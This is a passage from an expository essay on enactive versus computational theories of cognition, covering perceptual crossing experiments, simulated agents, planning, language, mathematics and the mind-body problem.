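Prinz's broader argument came from neuroscience. The brain has two main visual pathways, one usually associated with guiding movement and the other with recognising things. Prinz held that conscious seeing belongs to the second, and that no evidence linked this pathway to action. Barandiaran points out that Melvyn Goodale and David Milner, who proposed the division, later wrote that both pathways contribute to most ordinary actions. For example, visual illusions affect grasping more with an unpractised left hand than with a practised right one. This weakens Prinz's claim about the evidence, but it shows only that conscious vision serves action. To support Noë, it would have to show that acting, or knowing how to act, is part of seeing.

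Barandiaran also describes a computer version of the kitten experiment. Researchers record the sensor input of a simulated agent as it finds its way to a light, then feed the recording into an identical agent that can't move. The second agent's internal activity is qualitatively different. If the equations are deterministic, two identical agents with the same input and starting state must go through the same states, so the difference presumably begins with a small mismatch at the start. The moving agent can correct such a mismatch because its actions change its input, but the immobile one can't. The effect of a signal inside an agent can therefore depend on whether the agent influences the signal. This would also be true of a representational system with feedback.

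### Finding a light with one sensor

Sensory substitution devices convert signals meant for one sense into signals for another. In the late 1960s Paul Bach-y-Rita connected a television camera to a grid of vibrating points that pressed against a blind person's back. Users learned to recognise shapes and locate objects, but only if they controlled the camera themselves, moving it sideways, turning it or zooming in.

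The Compiègne group experimented with about the simplest device possible. *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012) describes experiments in which a blindfolded person used one light sensor connected to one vibrator. The vibrator was on when the sensor picked up light and off when it didn't, so the person received a single bit of information at any moment. People could still work out where a light was.

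A little geometry shows how movement makes this possible. Suppose the sensor is on the person's hand, points straight ahead and picks up a light at distance *d*. If the hand moves sideways by *x*, the person must turn it back through an angle θ to find the light again, where

tan θ = *x* / *d*

After moving 20 centimetres sideways, the hand must turn about 11 degrees to point at a light one metre away again, and about 22 degrees if the light is half a metre away. The turn needed to make up for a given sideways movement therefore depends on the light's distance. When the hand is still, the vibration is the same for a near light as for a far one.

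Lenay and Stewart conclude that perception here can't come from an internal analysis of the sensory information, because that information has nothing spatial in it. This is true of the vibration alone, but the brain also receives signals from the muscles and joints about where the arm is and how it has turned. It could combine these with the timing of the vibrations, as a navigator combines two compass bearings on a lighthouse, and calculate *d* = *x* / tan θ. That explanation also predicts that people succeed when they move and fail when they don't, so the experiment doesn't favor either explanation.

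The experiment rules out any "sandwich" model that starts with a picture from the senses, because the device gives only one bit at a time. Participants reported that they first noticed the vibration on the finger, but with practice their attention moved to the space they were exploring. They seem to explore in the same way whether the device responds with a touch, a sound or a light. Enactivists would expect this because they hold that perception depends on the relation between movement and sensation. Computationalists would also expect it, because all three signals carry the same bit.

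Neurons that change what they respond to as an animal moves are also open to both readings. Pak describes cells in monkeys that respond to objects near the arm wherever the arm is, and others that start responding to objects near the end of a tool while the monkey is using it. Pak takes them as evidence that perception and action can't be separated neatly, but a brain that represented objects by their position relative to the hand would need cells like these.

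Barandiaran sees a further problem for the strongest enactive position. However long someone explores an object, part of it will always be out of view, so the practical knowledge that Noë thinks makes the object seem whole must have some basis in the brain. Barandiaran thinks enactivists still have to explain how the brain combines this knowledge with what the person is doing now. He hopes for an explanation in terms of coordinated brain activity rather than representations, but for now the computationalist's answer is more developed.

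### Two people on an invisible ring

The experiment enactivists rely on most is about recognising another person, and it goes back to work by Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen, who let two-month-old babies and their mothers interact over a live video link. When the researchers replayed a recording of the mother from earlier in the session, her expressions were as lively as before but no longer responded to the baby's, and the babies became distressed. One explanation is that babies have an innate mechanism for detecting whether someone is responding to them. Another is that an interaction breaks down unless both partners are responsive, even if neither has such a detector.

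Malika Auvray, Lenay and Stewart designed a much simpler version for adults, which they reported in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (2009). It works like this:

1. Two blindfolded people sit in separate rooms. Each has one hand on a computer mouse and a finger of the other hand on a pad of small pins.
2. Moving the mouse left or right moves a sensor along a line 600 pixels long. The ends of the line join, so it is really a ring.
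3. When the sensor overlaps an object, the pins rise. Every object is four pixels wide and feels the same.
4. Each person can meet the partner's sensor, a fixed object that the partner can't feel, and a moving lure.
5. The lure stays 50 pixels from the partner's sensor, as if on a rigid rod, so it copies all the partner's movements exactly.
6. When the two sensors meet, both people feel it. When one person touches the other's lure, the other feels nothing.

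The researchers told participants that they might meet a fixed object, a moving object and their partner, but not how the moving object worked. Participants clicked the mouse whenever they thought they had met their partner. Ten pairs took part, and according to *Joint Perception of a Shared Object* they had three five-minute sessions.

Lenay and Stewart report what participants had been touching in the two seconds before each click, and how often they touched each thing in total. The last column compares the two shares, so a higher number means that touching that thing led to a click more often.

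| What the participant touched | Share of clicks | Share of contacts | Clicks relative to contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's sensor | 66% | 52% | 1.26 |
| Moving lure | 23% | 15% | 1.51 |
| Fixed object | 11% | 33% | 0.33 |

Two thirds of the clicks were correct, but the last column suggests that participants couldn't tell their partner from a lure with identical movements. A contact with the lure was about as likely to lead to a click as a contact with the partner, and either was about four times as likely to do so as a contact with the fixed object. Participants clicked on the partner more often than on the lure only because they met the partner more often.

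Participants met the partner more often because of how people search. Someone who feels a touch usually reverses to find the object again. When two sensors cross, both people feel a touch and reverse, so they keep crossing and stay near each other. When someone crosses a lure, that person reverses, but the partner has felt nothing and keeps moving, taking the lure along. Neither person has to recognise the other for this to work. It depends on both people searching, so a researcher studying either one alone would not find it. Lenay and Stewart therefore say that the pair succeeds at the task although the individuals fail.

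Of the experiments enactivists cite, this one is the most direct evidence against the hypothesis that each person has an inner detector for responsive partners and uses it to decide when to click. If that were true, contacts with the partner should have led to more clicks than contacts with the lure, but they didn't. The result doesn't count against inner representations in general. To avoid clicking on the fixed object, participants had to notice that the touches kept coming at the same place, which probably meant keeping track of where the earlier ones had been. Lenay and Stewart themselves explain the clicks by an individual rule of clicking when touches are frequent but come from something with no settled position.

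Some philosophers, including John Michael and Søren Overgaard, have objected to the stronger claim that the interaction is part of the participants' social understanding. They can point out that clicking automatically at random moments would also have favoured the partner. The figures in the table support this. Leaving out the fixed object, about 78% of contacts were with the partner and about 74% of clicks followed such contacts, so clicks distinguished the partner from the lure no better than contacts did. The interaction may only have brought the two people together, without being part of how they recognised each other.

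Lenay and Stewart used a variation to study imitation. Newborn babies reportedly copy facial expressions, although they can't see their own faces (some researchers doubt the reports). In this version, the thing that the partner could feel, the "body", was some way to one side of the sensor. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be the two people's displacements, with positive numbers to the right. If both are +30, the first person has to be 30 pixels to the right of the second to feel the second's body, and the second has to be 30 pixels to the right of the first. They can't both manage this, so they chase each other to the right. Both can feel each other at once only if

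*D*₁ + *D*₂ = 0

Participants could click to shift their virtual bodies relative to their sensors, though they couldn't tell where their bodies were. For six pairs, the two partners' offsets between body and sensor initially summed to 60 pixels, counting offsets in opposite directions as cancelling out. In three minutes, these pairs reduced the sum to 13 on average, so one partner's body stood about as far to the left of its sensor as the other's did to the right.

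This shows that two people can come to match without either of them representing the match. It is weaker as a model of imitation, because the researchers had told participants which way to click when they felt the pair drifting, and babies get no such instructions. In a third of the sessions, only one of the two clicked at all.

### Simulated partners

Computer simulations can show what the search strategy requires. In *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction?*, Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka (2007) built agents with one touch sensor and a small neural network, and used simulated evolution to select pairs that found each other and stayed close. At first the agents evolved to stop at whatever they touched. This often worked, since a stopped agent is easy to find, but it also left them stuck at fixed objects. They evolved to sweep back and forth, as people do, only after the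 researchers added a short delay between touching something and sensing it.

The delay led to the prediction that people with slower reactions should make wider sweeps. The simulated agents quickly learned to avoid a lure that copied the partner's movements but had more trouble with a fixed object, even though the lure seems harder to tell from a partner. The lure moves away on its own, whereas an agent sweeping back and forth over a fixed object gets a series of touches much like those from a partner. Di Paolo and colleagues suggest that people find fixed objects easier to tell from a partner because they can feel where their own hand is, a sense these agents lacked.

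In the newest simulations, researchers study the agents' inner workings in more detail. For *The Effect of Timescale Dependence on Dyadic Interactions* (2025), Severino, Winkler and Barwich ran simulated evolution a thousand times on networks of three artificial neurons. In 111 of the runs, the best agent still performed almost perfectly when they tested it from 36,000 starting positions for twice as long.

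One of these circuits usually barely reacts to the lure before returning to its previous state, because the lure passes so quickly. A partner and a fixed object both cause a series of touches, which moves the circuit into a different range of activity. In that range, it settles into a steady pursuit of the partner but keeps sweeping over the fixed object until it drifts away.

The researchers then slowed down or sped up one agent of a pair. The agents could usually cope with a partner up to about ten times faster or slower than themselves. Beyond that, they treated a slower partner as a fixed object and a faster one as a lure, which Severino and colleagues describe as misclassification.

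Both sides can use these results. Enactivists can say that three neurons are enough to solve the problem and that the solution works only when the two agents' speeds are compatible. Representationalists can say that the circuit ends up in different states for a partner and a fixed object, acts on the difference and sometimes gets it wrong. Hutto and Myin would describe the error as a response that misfired, as they do with the frog. The dispute about content therefore remains even when every state of the system can be inspected, which suggests that more recordings won't settle it. The agents also differ from the human participants in an important way, because they evolved to stay together and never had to judge whom they had met.

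*Wanting to be Understood* (2025) removes that reward. It gives simulated agents built-in drives and tests which ones make the agents prefer each other's company. Curiosity alone didn't, but rewards for influencing, imitating and anticipating the other agent did. These agents learn by predicting what will happen, so a representational system can also produce a stable social interaction. Such a system may need a drive that makes the other's responses matter to it, and enactivists would agree with that.

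### Becoming aware of the other person

To show that interaction can be part of someone's understanding and not just an aid to it, researchers needed evidence that participants knew when they were with their partner. Lenay and Stewart gave each object its own sound (a car horn, a lorry horn or a bicycle bell) and asked twenty participants after each two-minute session what each sound belonged to. Participants got all three right in 60 of the 80 cases, and in the last session 85% identified their partner correctly.

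Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, objected that the sounds made the task too easy, because a participant only had to notice which of the two moving sounds came up more often. They went back to identical touches and changed the instructions instead. Seventeen pairs in Tokyo played as teams and were encouraged to help each other. Each player could click once in each one-minute trial. A correct click earned the team a point and a wrong click lost it one.

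The median player was right 92% of the time. This time the partner and the lure differed in how players judged them as well as in the number of meetings. A contact with the partner led to a click 1.17% of the time, compared with 0.65% for the lure and 0.20% for the fixed object. Froese and colleagues attribute the result to the instructions to cooperate. But players also had only one click and lost a point for a mistake, which gave them good reason to wait until they were sure and may explain part of the result.

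After each trial in which they had clicked, players rated how clearly they had experienced their partner's presence, from 1 (no experience) to 4 (a clear experience). The average was 3.11 when both players clicked correctly and 2.75 when only one did. Wrong clicks averaged 2.89, so players who clicked correctly when their partner did not had no clearer an experience than players who clicked wrongly.

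The researchers also measured how much the players took turns in the ten seconds before a click. Let *T* be the number of moments they recorded in that time, *C*₁ the number in which the first player moved while the second kept still, and *C*₂ the number in which it was the other way round. Then

turn-taking = 4*C*₁*C*₂ / *T*²

The turn-taking score is 1 if each player moves for exactly half the time while the other waits, and 0 if only one ever moves. It averaged 0.23 before clicks in trials where both players were right, 0.14 in trials where only one was, and 0.11 before wrong clicks. A score of 0.23 could mean, for example, that each player moved alone for about a quarter of the time. Players who had taken turns more also tended to report a clearer experience. However, one player clicked correctly all eleven times and reported no experience of the partner.

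Two later studies found the same pattern in the ratings. Karlijn Hermans and colleagues gave adolescents a shorter version with six trials. In *The Feeling Is Mutual* (Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues, 2020), ten pairs in Mexico City played twenty trials each. They were less accurate than the players in Tokyo, with 72% of clicks correct. Players reported a clear experience of the partner after 44% of their clicks when both players were right, 20% when only the player reporting was right and 16% when that player was wrong. In an analysis that allowed for repeated measurements of the same people, being right had no detectable effect on clarity unless the partner was right too.

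The finding is reasonably secure, though the samples are small, but its meaning is less clear. Froese's group distinguishes a weak reading, on which the interaction partly makes up each person's separate experience, from a strong one, on which the two people share a single experience. They predicted that, if the strong reading were right, clicks within three seconds of each other would go with clearer experiences. Such clicks were more common when both players were right (about 25% probability, against 14% in other trials), but the timing had no clear effect on clarity beyond this. Once the analysis took the other factors into account, one partner's rating barely predicted the other's, which is not what one would expect if they shared an experience. The researchers suggest that the interaction itself may account for the match, but the result fits two separate experiences at least as well.

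A serious alternative to the weak reading is that each player's brain estimates how likely it is that the thing it keeps touching is responding to it. When the players take turns well, both get good evidence at about the same time, so both should click correctly, nearly together, and feel sure. When the exchange is poor, one of them may still click correctly by luck, but with less confidence. The partner's success would then be a sign that the evidence was good, but not part of the player's experience.

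Enactivists can reply that the comparison overlooks a difference, since the players created their exchange while the spectators only watched the goal. A computationalist can agree that the players produced their evidence together and still hold that each weighed it separately. Participatory sense-making is therefore a good description of how the evidence arose, but it remains open whether the understanding itself extends across two people.

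Froese's group continues this work at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) in Japan. Its current participant sheet, OIST's *Experiment Information* (2025), lists recordings of the brain, heart, skin and breathing alongside the usual device. Synchronised brain activity wouldn't show which account is right, because two brains receiving matching signals should show some synchrony on either one. A more informative experiment would replace one partner, without the other's knowledge, with a program that takes turns as well as a person does. If people felt the program's presence as clearly as a person's, the quality of the evidence would be enough to explain their experience, without appeal to the partner's own awareness. If they could reliably feel the difference even though the program's responses matched a person's in every measurable respect, computationalists would have a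 new result to explain.

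## Whether the enactive account reaches planning, language and mathematics

The players on the invisible ring could always find each other by touch, but people also think about things they can't currently touch, see or hear. A woman at home on a Sunday evening can work out how to get to a station across town on Monday morning, although nothing in her living room changes as she compares the routes.

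Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, called problems of this kind "representation-hungry". They accepted that some robots steer well without an inner model, but pointed out that those robots always had a suitable signal to steer by. Representation-hungry problems provide no such signal. The target may be absent, which covers anything far away, past, future or imaginary. Or it may be in plain view but what they call abstract, meaning that nothing about how its instances look, sound or feel sets them apart. The pope's ring, robes and staff don't look alike, so someone who thinks of them all as the pope's has to group very different signals together. Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, points out that the number 3 also counts as absent, because it sends no signals at all.

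### The closed bridge

Suppose the woman's train leaves at 8:30. Her usual walk over a bridge takes 20 minutes, but the council is closing the bridge on Monday. The way round by the canal lock takes 35 minutes, so she decides to leave at 7:55 instead of 8:10. To decide this, she has to remember that the bridge will be closed, leave it out of what she knows about the town, find another route and compare the times. A computationalist explains each step as an operation on an inner model. Place-cell sequences in rats about to set off are some evidence that brains do this.

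On Monday she forgets, walks to the bridge and misses the train. "If I'd gone by the lock," she thinks, "I'd have caught it." This thought is harder to explain than the plan. She would have discovered any mistakes in the plan by following it, but she will never encounter the Monday on which she went by the lock. Her thought can still be wrong, because the lock gates may have been open for a barge.

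Some representation-hungry problems don't involve language. Macaques who groom a high-ranking female tend to get her support in fights. Other macaques who have seen the grooming avoid fighting the groomers, even long afterwards. Clark and Toribio thought the natural explanation was that the monkeys remember who groomed whom and have some representation of rank.

Clark and Toribio argued only that nobody had yet explained such abilities without representations, not that the abilities are impossible without them. In their view, the sceptics had claimed more than their evidence supported. An enactivist could accept this and leave planning to the computationalists, but Stewart can't, because he wants one framework for all of cognitive science. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, also refuse to. They hold that the higher forms of cognition grew gradually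 out of the lower ones, and that our ancestors never needed inner representations along the way.

### Finding the way in a strange city

Facchin thinks the challenge wrongly assumes that the environment generally fails to supply information about absent things. In his view, absent things would create a need for inner representations only if that were true. He imagines Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport and wants to see Milan's cathedral. She has never been to Milan, so she has had no chance to form a map of the city in her head. She can still find the cathedral from the information around her, by following signs to the train, reading the underground map, asking people and looking at her phone.

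An obvious objection is that Benedetta must still pick out the right sign and understand it. Facchin answers that a system can be selective without representing anything. Female crickets find males by their song, and Barbara Webb's robot cricket does the same because its body is built to be deaf to other sounds. He claims only that Clark and Toribio haven't given a good reason to expect representations in Benedetta's head, not that there are none.

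He is right about a great deal of everyday planning, since the woman with the closed bridge could have looked at a map. But he sets aside dreams, in which the sleeper takes in almost nothing from outside, as exceptions to a general rule. Such exceptions count against the people he is defending, because they say that *no* thinking involves representations. The woman who regrets her choice of route is also a problem for them, even though she is awake and could ask the lock-keeper about the barges. She would still have to combine the answer with a walk she never took.

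### The cognitive gap

Froese and Di Paolo approach the problem through child development. Froese thinks the "cognitive gap" between a single cell and an adult who thinks abstractly is less mysterious than the gap between matter and experience, because every fertilised egg that becomes an adult crosses it. He thinks it looks impossible to cross only when scientists study one organism at a time. Chimpanzees and bonobos raised among people learn things that others of their species don't, and children who grow up without human company fail to develop the usual human abilities.

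Froese and Di Paolo's main example of how interaction might help comes from a film of a one-year-old and its mother. Froese and Di Paolo (2024), in *El enfoque enactivo*, the Spanish translation of an article from 2011, suggest that the scene could work like this:

1. The child stretches out an arm with a toy in its hand, perhaps with no thought of giving it to anyone.
2. The mother treats this as an offer, because accepting what someone holds out is what people around her do.
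3. She takes hold of the toy and the child lets go, which turns the movement into an act of giving.
4. The child has discovered something new to do with its mother, and can do it on purpose next time.

Neither of them could complete this act alone. For Froese and Di Paolo, an interaction is properly social when each person regulates their own side of it and can succeed only if the other person's regulation complements theirs. The toy also acquires a use that depends on what someone else wants. This is a small step towards thinking about things apart from one's own immediate needs, as planning requires.

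*Participatory Object Perception* (2016) ranks the evidence that interacting with other people helps to make detached perception possible. People in different cultures look at scenes differently, and a person's gaze draws other people's attention, but these facts show only that social context influences perception. Infants' move from exchanges with one person to exchanges with a person about an object is better evidence for the claim.

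In Nicaragua, most deaf people had only home-made gestures until new schools in Managua brought deaf children together in the late 1970s. The pupils began to create a sign language, which later pupils developed further. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 how well the first generation of signers, by then adults, understood stories in which someone is mistaken about where an object is. They mostly did badly, and they had few signs for thinking and knowing. Signers about ten years younger mostly did well. When tested again two years later, the older group had learned more of these signs and did better. Understanding these stories is a representation-hungry task, because nobody can see another person's false belief, and a shared language seems to have helped people do it.

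A computationalist can accept all of this, because learning from other people is one way to acquire inner representations. The enactive proposal also needs to explain what happens when the learner is alone. Froese and Di Paolo remark that Robinson Crusoe doesn't stop behaving like an Englishman on an empty island, and they list his ability to follow cultural norms when alone among the things that enactivists have yet to explain.

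Social interaction can't be the only route to planning, either. In a 2007 study by Caroline Raby and colleagues, western scrub-jays learned that they would get breakfast if they woke up in one compartment but not if they woke up in another. One evening the birds unexpectedly had pine nuts to store and, with no partner guiding them, hid more in the compartment without breakfast.

Froese's computer simulations show that interaction can structure what an individual senses and does, but he offers them only as proof that this is possible. Froese and Di Paolo also drew a testable prediction from the theory, that people would feel a partner's presence if the two had to agree on a direction, left or right, and then travel together as far as they could. The Tokyo experiment with shared points tested a similar idea, and its players reported feeling their partner's presence. This supports the theory's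 account of recognising other people, but not its account of planning.

### Many possibilities at once

Kiverstein and Rietveld address planning by building on Gibson's idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that the surroundings offer, such as sitting on a chair. In their version, affordances depend on the skills of a whole community, and a person is ready for many of them at once, over different lengths of time. Someone entering a library reaches for the door handle because they want to be through the door in a second, and silences their phone because they expect to be among readers for an hour or two. The longer activity limits how they go about the shorter ones.

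Kiverstein and Rietveld's own example of planning is catching the 17:30 train home for dinner. A commuter glances at a watch, finishes work, locks the office and takes the usual route, all as part of the longer activity of getting home. The train is on the other side of town, but the watch, the office routine and the family's expectations keep the commuter's actions coordinated with it. Kiverstein and Rietveld conclude that the commuter never has to stop engaging with the world to reason about a representation of the train.

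This describes a familiar journey well. It works less well for the closed bridge, because the woman plans on Sunday, when she isn't travelling, and she has to avoid her usual routine.

Kiverstein and Rietveld also discuss a harder example from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, who imagines his childhood home in New Jersey, including the position of the bathroom and the Jimi Hendrix poster in his bedroom. They suggest that Shapiro re-enacts looking round the house by putting himself into the states of readiness he would have there, without making the movements. Since they hold that perceiving doesn't involve representations, they see no reason why pretending to perceive should.

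Kiverstein and Rietveld accept the usual definition of a representation, and illustrate it with someone who remembers green walls as blue. Shapiro's re-enactment could be wrong in a similar way, by putting the poster on the wrong wall. Because the house is absent, the difference between the right version and the wrong one must depend on something in Shapiro. Kiverstein and Rietveld reply that the relevant correspondence is between a person's readiness and the affordances of the environment, and that no model in the head is needed. But a state of readiness that corresponds to a house Shapiro left decades ago, and that can be wrong about it, seems to fit their own definition of a representation.

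They admit that their framework lacks concrete details. Researchers could still derive a test from it. If remembering a scene is partly re-enacting how one looked at it, interfering with the looking should interfere with the memory. Roger Johansson and Mikael Johansson tested this in 2014. People saw objects on a screen and later answered questions about their arrangement while facing a blank screen. They did better when they looked at the part of the blank screen where the object had been than when they had to look elsewhere. The re-enactment account predicts this result, but so does a theory on which the brain stores a layout and uses eye position to search it.

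Mental rotation is similar. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of figures made from cubes and asked whether the two figures had the same shape. The time people took rose in a straight line with the angle between the figures, roughly as follows, with *t* in seconds and θ in degrees:

*t* = 1 + θ / 60

In a mental rotation experiment, people took about three seconds to compare two figures 120 degrees apart. One explanation is that people turn an inner model of the figure at a steady speed. Kiverstein and Rietveld could say that people pretend to turn a block, which would also take longer for larger angles. Until someone says what limits the speed of pretending, both explanations predict the same straight-line increase in response time with angle.

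### Talking with others and with oneself

In *Linguistic Bodies*, Di Paolo, Cuffari and De Jaegher (2018) try to explain how participatory sense-making leads to language, and language to solitary thought. They adopt Maturana's account of language and, as Baggio explains in *Gesturing Language*, connect it with their own theory of sensing and moving. They see language as a new way of being embodied, not an extra ability on top of existing ones.

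Their method is dialectical. Each stage of the model contains a tension, and the ways people deal with it lead to the next stage. When two people interact, for example, what each wants can conflict with where the interaction is going, as it did in the narrow corridor. People learn to regulate the interaction together, as the mother and child do with the toy. An act that works with one partner can work with others, so a whole community comes to treat an outstretched hand as an offer. In conversation, people take turns steering the exchange. They also learn to report what absent people have said. Eventually they can talk to themselves in the ways they have learned to talk to others.

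The psychologist Lev Vygotsky proposed in the 1930s that children's inner speech develops out of conversation. A child whose father calls "Careful!" at the top of the stairs may later say "careful" aloud when alone there, and later still only think it. On this account, the woman planning her journey is having a conversation with herself, in which she remarks that the bridge is closed and replies that she could go by the lock. The proposal explains how someone could reason in silence, a question Froese and Di Paolo had left open.

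If silent reasoning is partly talking to oneself, it should be harder to do while saying something unrelated. Michael Emerson and Akira Miyake found in 2003 that people who had to keep repeating "a-b-c" became slower at switching between addition and subtraction, presumably because they could no longer remind themselves what to do next.

Other evidence counts against the idea that reasoning always takes this form. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three patients with severe damage to the language areas of the brain. The patients could not reliably tell from the grammar of a sentence who had done what to whom, but they could still do sums in which the order of the numbers matters, such as 5 − 12, and sums with brackets. Di Paolo and colleagues could reply, correctly, that the patients had learned arithmetic by talking with teachers before they were ill, but that explains how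 they acquired the ability, not what they are doing when they use it.

Cuffari, Di Paolo and De Jaegher (2021) clarified the status of the abilities in their model in a reply to three commentators, and insisted that those abilities are social in origin. The patients don't refute that claim, but they show that an ability that is social in origin can later work in someone who can hardly converse.

### Grammar and new sentences

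An English-speaking child who can say "The dog that is barking is brown" can also ask "Is the dog that is barking brown?" The simplest rule for making the question would be to move the first "is" to the front, which gives "Is the dog that barking is brown?" In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got thirty children aged three to five to ask questions like this one. The children made various mistakes, but none of them made that one. They seemed to treat "the dog that is barking" as a unit, although adults rarely explain this to young children.

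The linguist Noam Chomsky thought children can do this because they are born expecting grammar to work with such units. His critics think children can learn it from the sentences they hear. Either way, a theory has to predict which mistakes children will make, and the stages in *Linguistic Bodies* don't. They help explain why a community's ways of speaking have authority over a child, but not how the child gets a question right when nobody has corrected the wrong version.

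An account of grammar based on interaction could make such predictions. In a study published in 1999, Nameera Akhtar taught children invented verbs in sentences with an unusual word order, such as "Elmo the car gopping". Two- and three-year-olds often copied the unusual order when they used the verbs themselves, while four-year-olds usually changed it to the normal English order. This suggests that young children begin by following their partner's way of speaking and later acquire a general pattern, a view enactivists would welcome. But a four-year-old who applies the general pattern to a verb they have only heard used differently must have retained the pattern in some form, which a computationalist will call a representation.

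New sentences raise the same problem for adults. Probably nobody has written "The giraffe apologised to the kettle" before, yet every reader knows that the giraffe apologised. Merleau-Ponty distinguished routine speech, which uses a community's established meanings, from creative speech, which makes new meanings out of them. Kiverstein and Rietveld say that adults train children to follow patterns of similarity until the children can go on in the same way. Moyal-Sharrock (2019), in *From Deed to Word*, likewise treats language as an extension of action and rejects Hutto and Myin's view that thought with content differs in kind from the cognition that came before it. These descriptions are plausible, but enactivists have yet to explain why all English speakers go on in the same way with a new sentence and take the giraffe to be the one who apologised.

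Fodor's inner sentences were meant to explain how people handle new sentences. Neural networks that learn from text can now do this without any built-in grammar of the kind he had in mind, but they are computational systems too, so their success doesn't support the enactive explanation much.

### Counting, walking and turning

Mathematics looks like the least promising subject for enactivists, because numbers have no physical effect on our senses and some proofs concern collections that nobody could finish counting. The cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez wrote the chapter on infinity in the 2010 book that begins with Stewart's chapter. He and the linguist George Lakoff had already argued in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that people form mathematical ideas by carrying over the structure of familiar bodily activities, through mappings that Núñez and Lakoff call conceptual metaphors.

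| Familiar activity | How it carries over to numbers | What it makes easy to see | Where it stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering objects | Adding is putting two piles together | 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 | Nobody can have a pile of −2 objects |
| Walking along a path | A number is a place on the path | −2 is two steps behind the starting point | It doesn't show why −1 × −1 = 1 |
| Turning round | Multiplying by −1 is a half-turn about zero | Two half-turns bring you back, so −1 × −1 = 1 | In three dimensions the order of two turns matters, whereas 2 × 3 = 3 × 2 |

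The third metaphor even makes sense of the square root of −1, which puzzled mathematicians for centuries. Two quarter-turns make a half-turn, so a number that acts as a quarter-turn gives −1 when multiplied by itself.

Núñez's account of infinity works in a similar way. With cups and saucers, people can show that there are equally many by pairing them off. They also know that if they take some cups away, there are fewer than before. For finite collections these two ways of comparing never conflict. But every whole number *n* can be paired with the even number 2*n*:

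1 ↔ 2, 2 ↔ 4, 3 ↔ 6, and so on

The whole numbers can be paired with the even numbers so that nothing is left over on either side, although the even numbers are what remains after removing the odd ones. In the nineteenth century Georg Cantor took such a pairing to mean that two collections are the same size, so there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. Núñez sees this as a metaphor that extends everyday pairing beyond what anyone could complete.

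This account explains well where Cantor's idea came from and why it strikes beginners as odd, but it explains less well what happened next. Once Cantor had made pairing the test of whether two collections are the same size, he proved that any attempt to pair the whole numbers with all the endless decimals leaves some decimals out. That result doesn't depend on anyone's choice, and it would hold even for creatures that had never paired anything.

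Some of the evidence that mathematical ideas have bodily sources comes from gesture. Tyler Marghetis and Núñez studied graduate students in mathematics as they worked on a proof, and reported in 2013 that the students moved their hands as if following something in motion when they talked about continuity, although its formal definition doesn't mention motion. The gestures may show that the students were reasoning with ideas of motion, or they may only have accompanied the reasoning.

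Núñez has also tested how much the body contributes without help from culture. In a study published in 2012, he and his colleagues asked Yupno people in the mountains of Papua New Guinea to place numbers along a line. Adults who had never been to school used only the two ends of the line, while people who had been to school spread the numbers along its length. The Yupno walk along paths like everyone else, so the number line seems to require more than the bodily experience of walking, even though it seems natural to people who have used rulers since childhood.

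So Núñez's claims are testable, and the results have shown how much culture contributes. But the claims don't help enactivists do without representations. A mapping from turning to multiplying relates one concept to another, and Lakoff and Núñez describe it as a mechanism in the mind, so a computationalist could accept every row of the table.

### Signs that someone uses

Since the 1990s Harvey has criticised the idea of explaining thought by inner representations. He points out that in the ordinary sense of representing, someone uses one thing to stand for another to somebody. A transport company, for example, uses a coloured diagram to stand for the railway lines to passengers. If a scientist says that activity in the brain represents a route, Harvey asks who is using that activity, and to whom it represents the route. For him maps, words and written sums are public signs that people use,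 and cognitive science should explain how people came to use them rather than assume that similar signs in the head cause us to think. In a footnote, Froese and Di Paolo similarly suggest that it would probably be more productive to explain the idea of an inner mental representation by social and cultural factors than the other way round.

Written mathematics gives this view some support. In 2007 David Landy and Robert Goldstone asked people whether certain equations had to be true, and varied the spacing between the symbols. People made many more mistakes when the spacing grouped the symbols wrongly, for instance by putting *a* + *b* close together in *a* + *b* × *c*, where the multiplication should come first. If people simply translated the marks into inner symbols and applied the rules of algebra, the spacing shouldn't matter. Doing algebra seems to involve a trained way of looking at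 marks on paper, and someone doing a sum silently may be imagining the marks.

Millikan's theory offers an answer to Harvey's question about who uses an inner sign. In her frog example, the part that makes the tongue snap uses the signal without having to read or understand anything. Harvey might say that "sign" is then the wrong word, since a tongue muscle isn't somebody. But the scrub-jays had no public signs, and they still stored food where they would otherwise have gone hungry in the morning. Whatever we call the state of the bird's brain that evening, it made the bird prepare for a lack of food that it couldn't yet see or feel.

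## Lived experience and the mind-body problem

The scrub-jays prepared for a hungry morning, but we can't tell from the experiment whether it felt like anything to be one of them. Most cognitive scientists can leave that question aside, but enactivists have to address it because they want their theory to cover lived experience and because Stewart makes the mind–body problem a test of any paradigm. His own answer is that cognition is something a living body does, but this doesn't explain why any of that activity comes with experience.

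When someone picks up a cup of hot tea, a physiologist can follow the signals from the fingertips to the brain and back to the muscles that loosen the grip. Even if this account were complete, one could still ask why the heat feels the way it does. Philosophers call this the explanatory gap. David Chalmers used the term "hard problem of consciousness" for the question of why there is any experience at all. Functionalists face this problem too, since it seems that a state could play the role of pain without feeling painful.

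### The lived body and the living body

In *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, Thompson thinks the usual way of stating the mind-body problem makes the gap between mind and body look wider than it is. Descartes treated mind and matter as two kinds of thing with nothing in common. Thompson instead compares two descriptions of the same body. The living body is the organism that a biologist studies, and the lived body is that organism as its owner experiences it. He calls the question of how the two relate the body-body problem.

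A physiologist sees a hand holding a teacup as an object with bones and nerve endings. The person holding the cup attends to the cup and hardly notices the hand, but still feels the heat in their fingers as their own. Phenomenologists call this pre-reflective self-awareness, meaning that people are aware of themselves as the ones perceiving and acting without having to think about it. People can also experience the body as a thing. If someone touches their right hand with their left, the right hand feels like a warm, solid object, until it begins to feel the left hand touching it. Merleau-Ponty noticed that the hands can switch between touching and being touched, but neither can quite do both at once.

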